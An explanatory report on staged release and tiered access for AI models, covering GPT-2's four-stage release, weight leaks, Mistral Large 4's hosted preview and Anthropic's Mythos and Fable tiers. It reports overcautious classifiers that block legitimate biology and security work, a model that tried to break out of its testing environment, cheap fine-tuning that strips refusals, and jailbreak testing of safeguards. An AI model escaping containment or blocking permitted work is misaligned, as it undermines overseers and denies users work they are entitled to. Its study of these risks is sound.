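# Staged release and tiered terms of access for AI models

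## What is staged access to an AI model?

Staged access means opening an AI model in steps, or on different terms for different people, instead of giving everyone the same access at once. It takes two main forms. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to more people over time, or gives them more of it, deciding before each step whether to go ahead. With access tiers, the developer sorts users into classes, each with its own safeguards, duties and permitted uses. A developer can do both with the same model. Under either form, how much control the developer keeps depends mostly on where the model's files are stored.

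### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A language model is a set of files, the most important of which hold the weights, the learned numbers (often billions of them) that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and owns or rents suitable hardware can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning needs little data and computing power compared with the original training, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*, a paper on what people need before they can use a released model.

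A developer can let people use a model without releasing its weights. Under hosted access, the model stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run, and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. If the developer instead posts the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. "Open source" is a stronger and more disputed label. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Brammer (2023) notes that some companies have used the term for models that don't meet the established definition of open-source software.

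A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, while filters on requests and answers, and the monitoring that catches repeated abuse, are separate software. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, distinguish a model from a system for this reason. A chatbot is a system, with a model at its centre and an interface, moderation tools and usage logs around it. Someone who downloads only the weights gets the refusals but none of the other safeguards, and the refusals can be removed. Brammer cites researchers who stripped them from Llama 2-Chat 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reports that thousands of model variants with the safeguards deliberately removed are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers can try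 to build protections that survive tampering, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls these approaches "early-stage and technically demanding".

Developers also set written rules for how their models may be used. Terms of service are the contract for using a hosted model, and they normally include a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. A licence grants legal permission to use downloadable weights and may attach conditions. The two can be worded almost identically, but terms of service are much easier to enforce. A host can watch for breaches and close the offender's account. A developer that has released its weights mostly cannot see what people do with them, and going to court takes time and money, as Solaiman (2023) observes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

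The same difference determines whether a developer can reverse a release. Meta released its language model Galactica with a public demo and withdrew the demo within three days, after people pointed to risks such as disinformation. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before releasing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage, and the company then lost control of the schedule. A developer can take weights down from the sites that distribute them, which makes new copies harder to get, but it cannot take back the copies that people already have.

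Hosted access has drawbacks for users. The host can change the model without notice or block an account at any time. Someone with a local copy can keep using the same version for as long as the hardware runs, and can keep sensitive data on site. A researcher who needs repeatable results therefore has good reason to want the weights, whatever their view of openness.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) makes the best-known case for keeping models hosted. He observes that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the model without giving them the weights. He calls this controlled, arm's-length contact between a user and an AI system "structured access."

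Structured access needs controls on use, which govern who may do what with the model. These can be technical, such as a filter, or procedural, such as vetting applicants. His main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, a text generator that the company offered only through its own servers. OpenAI allowed some uses outright (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam), and judged the rest case by case. He suggests that the developer could also offer different tiers to different types of user. But users could get around these controls if they could retrain the model or build an unrestricted copy, so structured access also needs controls on modification and reproduction. Hosting the model provides most of those automatically, because the user has no file to modify.

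Shevlane thinks a developer can't get the same effect by publishing only part of a model, because no amount of disclosure limits people to beneficial uses. His evidence is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the complete model.

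For similar reasons, Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI released the model's weights in 2019 in increasing sizes. The smaller versions were worse at everything, harmful or not, and nothing prevented people from altering them. Brammer does call that release structured access, which is confusing. Shevlane's usage is clearer because it distinguishes controlled access to a model from the gradual release of its weights. His idea is still current. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that users reach the most capable systems only through hosted interfaces or structured access agreements, with identity checks, logging and revocable access. It also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access regime.

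### From fully closed to fully open

Lending and giving away are not the only options. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, looked at generative AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them along a gradient of six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher is an example.
2. Gradual or staged: the system comes out in stages, with time between them to study harms and watch for misuse. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months.
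3. Hosted: people use the model through a simple interface and can do little more than enter a request and read or view the result, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. Cloud-based or API: programmers can build on the model and sometimes fine-tune it, while the developer keeps track of their activity. GPT-3 started here.
5. Downloadable: people can obtain the model itself, but the developer holds back other parts, such as the training data. Meta's OPT-175B is the example.
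6. Fully open: everything is there to download, training data and code included. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research community, belongs here.

Gating, or limiting access to approved applicants, is a further decision in her scheme. Hosted, API and downloadable models can each be gated or open to everyone. She considers gating unreliable for downloads because researchers in the same circles share files, but she still counts it as a barrier.

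Solaiman sees a tension between concentrating power and limiting risk along the whole gradient. At the closed end, a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, decide how systems behave for people all over the world, and outsiders can barely audit them. Toward the open end, more people can examine and adapt a system, but the developer has less and less control over misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that opening the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping the weights of others closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

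Shevlane disputes half of this. He argues that giving away weights lets each recipient use the model but gives them no power over how anybody else uses it. The people with the least power don't necessarily gain the most from this freedom, since an employee cannot use a workplace surveillance system on their boss. Spreading political power would require giving people a say in the rules of access, and once a developer has published its weights, there are no such rules left to decide. This is a good argument against equating downloadable weights with democracy. It is a weaker response to researchers or small companies that want to avoid depending on the host, and it relies on outside governance of hosted models. Shevlane acknowledges the worry that developers with commercial interests will make these decisions badly or without accountability.

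In a report for IST, Brammer builds on Solaiman's gradient to define seven levels of access, numbered 0 to 6. Publishing a technical paper is a separate level, just above fully closed. API access is divided into ordinary queries and a "modular" form that shows researchers more of the model's workings, and downloads are divided into gated and non-gated. The report rates six kinds of risk at each level. The risk of malicious use rises from low for a closed model, through low-medium for query access and medium-high for downloads, to high for a fully open one. Other risks do not rise as steadily. For example, the risk from abilities the developer did not foresee rises slightly when a paper is published, falls under API access, where the developer can observe what users discover, and rises again with downloads. The ratings come from interviews, a survey and the judgement of a working group, so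 they are better read as an ordering than as measurements. The matrix covers only risks, and the benefits of access are discussed in the surrounding text.

### Available and accessible

A place on either scale shows what a developer offers, but not how many people can use it. Solaiman and colleagues call a component available if the developer has released it, and accessible if people have what they need to use it. They group those needs under resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces, APIs and the skill required) and utility (whether the model is useful for the person's purpose, for instance in their own language).

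Cost alone can keep people from running a model they are allowed to download. Most people who may download Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, have no practical way to run it themselves. It needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips to run at reduced numerical precision, which cost $200,000 at about $25,000 each, before servers and electricity. At its original precision, with inputs of the maximum length, it needs twelve chips, or $300,000. In early 2025, outside companies that hosted the model charged around $16 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so $200,000 would have bought about 12.5 billion tokens.

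Using a closed model through a text box requires only a browser. In her talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked who in the audience had used a language model through an app and who had hosted one themselves using the programming language Python. Far fewer had hosted one. The convenience of apps also helps people with bad intentions. She mentions the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on his plan with ChatGPT, a closed model that required no technical skill.

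An open-weight model can reach fewer people than a closed one, chiefly when it is very large and nobody hosts it cheaply. Other companies can offer an open-weight model through their own interfaces. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Solaiman and colleagues note that a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters (roughly, weights) runs on a personal computer. Access also depends on language. The documentation they compare lists eight languages for Llama 3.1 and several dozen for DeepSeek v3.

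### Four choices in any release

Each scale squeezes several decisions into a single line, and some releases fit badly. Solaiman files GPT-2 under staged release because that is how it first came out, while remarking that it might count as downloadable today. BLOOM sits at the fully open end, yet its licence restricts how people may use it. It helps to take the decisions apart. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, separated what a developer releases, when, and to whom. They mentioned conditions on use only in passing, as something that might come with approval of an applicant. Those conditions deserve a place of their own, because a developer can tighten or loosen them without changing anything else. That gives four choices:

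- Which components: weights, code, training data, documentation, or none of these and only the use of a hosted model.
- To whom: the public, applicants whom the developer judges one by one, or people who have passed an audit.
- When: at once, on a fixed date, after periodic reviews, or once some outside event has happened, such as another group replicating the work.
- On what terms: the licence or usage policy, and the safeguards that stay switched on.

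In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps over time. The steps can differ in model size, as they did with GPT-2. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests releasing research papers first, then an API, then the weights. In either case, the pause between steps gives the developer a chance to stop. Access tiers set different terms for different audiences and need no timetable. A developer can give the public a model with strict safeguards on the same day that it gives vetted specialists the model with looser ones. Developers can also set different terms for different components. Alibaba, for example, gave the smaller models in its Qwen2 family more permissive licences than the larger ones.

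The table below shows the four choices for GPT-2, Celer 2.6, and Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes Celer 2.6, a family of three models. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are a hosted pair, with stricter safeguards on the version for general users.

| Release | Which components | To whom | When | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Weights, in four sizes | Anyone, at each stage | Over nine months in 2019 | No technical control on later modification |
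| Celer 2.6 | Weights of the smallest model (5 billion parameters); hosted access or licensed copies of the two larger ones | Anyone for the smallest; licensed customers for the middle one; licensed customers and a waitlist for the largest | 2026, with a staged rollout of the largest | Free local use of the smallest; licences and managed controls for the larger ones |
| Claude Fable and Claude Mythos | No weights; hosted access only | General users for Fable; approved users for Mythos | 2026 | Stricter safeguards for Fable, looser ones for Mythos |

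## What happens when weights are released in stages?

A developer that publishes weights in stages gets several chances to stop, but it can't take back weights it has already published. The main question about any staged release is therefore whether the developer could learn something between stages that would make it stop. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the original example, and OpenAI documented it in unusual detail.

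### Four sizes of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that predicts the next word in a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT. It could continue a given opening coherently for a page or more, though not reliably. About half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. It sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

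OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company listed the uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media content, and automated spam and phishing. It released the smallest model and code for generating text from it, but withheld the larger weights, the training code and the dataset.

At that point OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the same post, and said that the pauses should also give people time to discuss what the models meant for society. It also used partnership-based sharing, giving selected researchers the larger models before the public got them.

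| Date in 2019 | Size of the newly public model | What OpenAI released or shared alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data and a baseline for detection research; the two larger models went to partners only |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a template agreement for sharing models between organisations |
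| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code and a model for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, because the company had miscounted.

The May update also explains how OpenAI decided on the second step. OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human effort that took, and how soon others would build and publish something similar. It also looked at evidence of actual use, asked experts to help it guess at uses it couldn't see, and considered how much demand there was for the model for beneficial uses. OpenAI judged the medium model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and thought many others could already train a model as capable as the medium one. The update set no threshold for any of these factors, and OpenAI said it was still uncertain about some of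 them.

### What the partners studied

By August four research organisations were analysing both the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

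In an early test by Cornell researchers, 72% of one group of subjects judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and chosen which ones to show, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post.

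For the final step, Cornell compared the credibility of text from three model sizes on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is sound for the last step alone, but the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model, and OpenAI had already made most of that gain public in August. A developer that compares each release only with the one before can approve every step, even if it would have refused the total increase.

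Detection went less well. OpenAI had said in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while the methods then available were right in the low to mid 90s. On a million human-written posts, a detector that wrongly flags 5% raises 50,000 false alarms, while one that wrongly flags 0.1% raises 1,000. In November OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. It recommended adding human judgement, information about where a text came from, and public education.

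The detection work gave one reason to publish the large model. Text from larger models was harder to recognise, but detectors trained on it were more accurate and more robust, so researchers needed the large model or a great deal of its output to build good detectors. Publishing the detector also made it easier to evade, since anyone could test their text against it and adjust the text until it passed.

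CTEC's finding was the most worrying of the set. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on four ideological positions (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and showed that the models could generate propaganda for each. An extremist group with the weights could therefore do the same, although CTEC had not found one doing so.

### Outsiders rebuild the model

OpenAI did not expect to keep GPT-2 to itself for long. In February it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, and said only that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give everyone else time for discussion.

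A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimated the time and money needed to copy the model. Howard had helped develop the kind of pre-training that such models use. Training GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month, so he assumed that a model ten times larger would take eighty. Renting ten eight-processor servers at about $5,300 each a month would cost roughly $50,000, and trial and error might double that. Someone could instead buy an eight-processor machine for around $20,000 and train the model in ten months. He expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

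By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Yet nobody had publicly released a model at GPT-2's full size of 1.5 billion parameters. Several groups were deliberately withholding models. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large model, and AI21 Labs published its text generator only at a size that others had already made public. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of GROVER, a similar model built partly to study detection.

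This restraint ended after the August step, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, who disagreed with it, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion replica in *OpenGPT-2*, along with a web page where anyone could try it. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. The two lead replicators were 23 and 24 years old, and according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, they wanted to show that this kind of work did not take an elite laboratory. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, another replicator describes how much of the trouble came from error messages and out-of-date documentation for Google's specialised AI chips. Problems like these slow people down but permanently stop few of them.

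### Could anything have stopped the last step?

OpenAI said in August that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could plausibly change the plan. It did not say what kind of finding or how much misuse would lead it to do so.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or actual cases of misuse. This is some evidence against misuse, but it is weaker than it would be for a hosted model, because people ran GPT-2 on their own machines, where OpenAI could not watch them. Anyone competent who used it for propaganda would also have had no reason to say so. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

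The partners' research contained bad news, but this didn't delay the release. CTEC had demonstrated the propaganda risk, and the detector was well short of the accuracy OpenAI had thought a working system would need. OpenAI hadn't made the release conditional on either result, so it broke no promise, but it is hard to tell from the record what result would have been bad enough to delay it.

One of OpenAI's reasons for finishing the staged release had little to do with the model's risks. Although others had released larger language models since August, OpenAI said it continued with its plan partly to give the AI community "a test case of a full staged release process". A full process includes the last stage, so this was a reason to publish almost regardless of what the partners found. But stopping in November would have achieved little, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could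 already download one.

GPT-2's staged release produced research that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Partners tested the full model for months before the public had it, and other developers copied the approach. But the case doesn't show how a developer would behave if the evidence favored halting a release and halting it would still be effective.

### Hype, closure and time to prepare

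Many academics who worked on language thought little of the staged release. Howard summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special technically and that OpenAI had withheld it mainly to generate media hype. People were still joking about the supposed danger when the last model came out, and The Next Web headlined its report *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

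Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier model, but he thought the critics had missed the point. Showing that something is possible is often the hardest step in a technology, and he thought few people had taken the danger of machine-written disinformation seriously until they saw it. He compared a sudden release to a "zero-day", a software flaw that becomes public before anyone has had a chance to fix it. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, went further and called the decision justified, arguing that fake content had never been so easy to make.

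Howard's own objection was that delay would hold back defenders more than the most serious attackers. A foreign government planning to sway an election could easily find $100,000, but small organisations, including many that might build defences, could not. He also argued that people who couldn't try the model would have trouble understanding what it could do. He ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release it. I find his argument about defenders more persuasive than the charge of hype, which is about OpenAI's motives and, even if true, would not make the release any safer.

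The worry about closed research looks better founded in hindsight. Solaiman plotted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers limited or closed access to language models more often after GPT-2 than before it. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly open or nearly so, while large companies kept their strongest models closed. She suggests that powerful models call for more care, and that more large companies had become able to build models and keep them in-house. The timing alone isn't enough to show that developers were following GPT-2's example.

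Another weakness was that OpenAI arranged its research partnerships itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended that outside audits take place during a staged release and that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results. A board would ease that worry and could also pick testers with a wider range of uses in mind.

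### Two leaks

Each stage of GPT-2's release had its own weights, so publishing the 355-million-parameter model did not reveal the weights of the full one. Later releases lacked this protection. Stable Diffusion had a single set of weights, and when they leaked 12 days into Stability AI's hosted stage in 2022, the company could no longer stage access to the model. Solaiman concludes that a developer releasing a model in stages has to invest in preventing leaks as well as in safety research.

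Meta restricted access differently in 2023, giving the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers whose applications it had approved. The weights soon leaked to the public. Solaiman sees this weakness in all gated downloads, since approved users can pass the files on.

Each additional recipient makes a leak of the weights more likely, because it takes only one person to pass them on. Suppose each approved recipient has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500. The 1% is invented, but the chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients for any individual risk above zero. Vetting can lower the risk per person, but a programme that aims to serve a large research community keeps adding people, which raises the overall risk.

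A leak ends all the remaining stages of a release. The developer can no longer finish testing and fix any problems before the public has the model, or choose not to publish it. People who never applied for access also get the same file as those who did.

### Why the order matters

Publishing weights is irreversible, which matters more for misuse than for ordinary defects. If a published model gives bad medical advice, the developer can publish a better version, and most users will want it. But people who value a model's ability to help them break into computers will keep the old version even if the developer publishes one without that ability.

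A developer can always publish later, so a pause is useful if it might reveal a reason not to publish. Suppose p is the chance that the developer should not publish the model, L is the net harm of publishing it in that case, and d is the chance that the pause would then reveal the problem and lead the developer to stop. The expected benefit of pausing is roughly p × d × L, and the pause is worthwhile if that exceeds the loss from delay. If p is 5%, d is 50% and L is 100 units of harm, the benefit is 2.5 units.

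The formula leaves out false alarms and the time that a pause gives other people to prepare, which was much of the reason for staging GPT-2's release. It does show how much depends on d. If a developer would publish whatever it found, d is zero, and the pause can't prevent any harm by stopping the release. Repairs made during the pause might still help if they aren't undone once other people have the weights.

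### Hosted first, weights later

Developers that want a trial period before publishing can keep the weights on their own servers throughout it. The usual sequence has four steps:

1. The developer offers the model through an API, with filters and monitoring around it. It may give selected testers a version with fewer restrictions.
2. It watches what people do, including which harmful requests succeed and which harmless ones the model refuses.
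3. It repairs what it can, by training the model further or changing the safeguards.
4. It publishes the weights, usually of the repaired version.

The developer can call off the release at any point before the fourth step. This approach avoids the weakness in Meta's arrangement because no approved outsider needs to hold a copy of the weights. It doesn't protect against every leak, as Stability AI found.

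Some open-weight releases don't include a trial. The French developer Mistral AI announced Mistral Large 3 with the weights already open, but it began the release of the next model in the line with a hosted preview.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened an API preview of Mistral Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, on 6 October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral promotes it for programming and defence against cyberattacks. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reported that the public release would follow on 27 October, and that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would test a version with fewer safety restrictions before then. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would come out once security tests were complete.

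The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days after the date Cybernews had given. This still met the deadline in Mistral's announcement, which was the end of the month according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The hosted stage had lasted 23 days. Solaiman says serious research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes months or years.

The preview seems to have changed the model. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* describes the published version as an upgrade, after testing with governments and corporate users that helped improve its performance. According to news.at, Mistral also acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted the safeguards accordingly. It is unclear whether the preview prompted the change to the safeguards. No published finding from the preview is known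 to have affected the decision to release, and the coverage gives no reason for the two days.

Mistral disclosed one worrying result at the launch. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, said the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected this and been able to prevent it. Mistral went ahead with the release, and anyone who now runs the model has to provide their own containment.

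Improving the model between preview and release also complicates testing. When Mistral opened the preview, it was still training the model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers, and it expected large, rapid gains in the following weeks. Testers who started in early October therefore worked with an earlier version than the one people can download. A developer can address this by freezing the model and repeating the important tests before release. Otherwise, the repaired model will have had less outside testing than the version it replaces.

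Stock said of the last step that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access." Mistral's licence requires a separate agreement from anyone who wants to sell the model as a service, but it can't recover files that people have already downloaded.

### What a hosted trial cannot test

The biggest gap in a hosted trial is that it doesn't test what happens when people retrain the model, because they use it as the developer has set it up. Even if the trial finds few successful attacks on the safeguards, someone who later downloads the weights may remove those safeguards by retraining.

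Two of Mistral's own figures illustrate the difference. The company says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it has measured among open models. It also says the model solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking tasks on which some closed models scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Mistral presents this as an advantage for defenders, who often must prove a flaw is real before they can fix it. But the refusal rate describes the model as Mistral released it, and the Cybench score is a better guide to what the model can do if somebody trains the refusals away.

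Some APIs allow fine-tuning, which gives a developer partial evidence of how people would retrain the model once they had its weights. The evidence is partial because the host can inspect the training examples, reject some of them and delete the resulting model, none of which is possible when people retrain the weights on their own computers. The people the developer most needs to learn about may also not use the API at all. If Mistral has promised to release the weights by the end of the month, someone planning an attack can wait until then and work unobserved.

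To find out how a model behaves after hostile retraining, someone has to retrain it before publication. The developer can do this itself, but then the test isn't independent. It can also give the weights to a few outside specialists, as OpenAI did when its partners tested GPT-2. CTEC needed to fine-tune the model for its propaganda experiments, so being able to prompt it would not have been enough. Each specialist with a copy could also leak it, so a developer has to weigh a better test against the risk that the weights leak before the test is finished.

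## How is a hosted model opened to more users step by step?

A developer can close access to a hosted model again after any step, but it can't take back what users have already made with the model, such as a working cyberattack. At each step, the developer therefore decides how many people get access and how much of the model's ability they can use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made both decisions several times in 2026 for its Mythos line.

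### From 12 names to about 200 organisations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

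The group that got the model, on condition that they used it for defence, was called Project Glasswing. The announcement listed 12 participants: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so the first stage began before the public knew the model existed.

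Anthropic hoped to offer models this capable to everyone eventually. It said this would require new safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a forthcoming Opus model. Opus models are weaker, so a gap in the safeguards would do less damage.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, among them suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose them based on how much harm an attack on their software could do, according to its post *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the post doesn't list, before it could use the model.

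According to the post, the expansion followed several weeks of work with the first partners, open-source maintainers, the security industry and the US government. The post also gives a reason to widen access quickly, whatever the first stage had shown. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without protection against misuse. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and about 200 organisations is at most 0.1% of that.

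### One model, two products

In its June expansion post, Anthropic also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. Seven days later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned a version for selected biology researchers with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones left on,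 so approved users would get more freedom only in their own field.

Anthropic's statements of 2 June and 9 June seem to conflict, probably because it dropped one of its two demands in between. It said on 9 June that it had been improving the safeguards for months, so most of that work can't have happened in the intervening week. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were strong and also precise enough to leave legitimate work alone. A week later it accepted imprecise ones. It had tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and they passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist could expect many more interruptions.

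Anthropic's evidence that the safeguards were strong came mostly from people trying to break them. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find, produced no universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as if its safeguards were absent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Another partner found that Fable complied with none of its single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known tricks. Real attackers can spread a task over many requests, so this result is weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop them.

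Anthropic thought it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. Opening the model to everyone therefore continued the testing on the public. This round was short because Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US government directive.

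Some stages in the Fable launch were due to limited computing capacity, not danger. Anthropic planned to include the model in its subscriptions until 22 June, then charge subscribers extra for it until the company had enough capacity to include it again. Outsiders can distinguish a stage like this from one introduced for safety only by the stated condition for ending it.

Anthropic kept the split into two products after the first version. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* dates Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to a few days before OpenAI's launch on 3 September. The 5.2 versions followed on 9 November. According to a roundup by TecAdmin (2026), a technology blog, Anthropic said Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, so it was still working to reduce the mistaken blocking it had accepted in June.

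| Date in 2026 | Who could use which model | What Anthropic tied the step to |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 12 named participants and over 40 other organisations: Mythos Preview | Defensive work on important software |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations: Mythos Preview | Harm an attack on them could do; security requirements |
| 9 June | The public: Fable 5. Glasswing partners: Mythos 5 | Safeguards "robust enough" for Fable; existing membership for Mythos |
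| 6 October | Qualifying security professionals: Mythos 5.1 and other models | A successful application to one of three access tiers |
| 9 November | The public: Fable 5.2. Verified organisations and some business customers: Mythos 5.2 | Verification in cybersecurity or life sciences, or use through Anthropic's Claude Security product |

Anthropic had said it would not put Mythos Preview on general sale, and it never did. But nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, the public could use a model of the same class, with classifiers in place.

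### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Carbon

Google used a much shorter first stage. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and cybersecurity, on 28 October and gave it to some cyber defenders that week. Other partners were to get access later through its Fairwind Program, which Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* describes as a group of 650 that includes Accenture and CrowdStrike. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the purpose is to let defenders such as governments and healthcare providers build better protection before new threats arrive.

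Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Google intended to gather feedback and refine the safeguards before wider release. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model* reprints the launch message from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who promised both a gradual rollout and "wider availability soon". Google had evidently planned the wider release before anyone outside the company had given feedback on the first stage.

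Carbon went on sale on 10 November to developers, businesses and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, which costs $100 a month in the United States. The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers* covers prices, usage limits and new features, but does not mention any change to the safeguards or any finding from the preview. Thirteen days is long enough to fix a classifier that keeps blocking ordinary security work, but short for a defender who has to find and repair flaws in a large system.

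### A long wait and a short rollout for GPT-6 Astra

Most of OpenAI's delay in releasing Astra came before any customer had the model. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for matching precautions to a model's risks.

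OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and gave its definition. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

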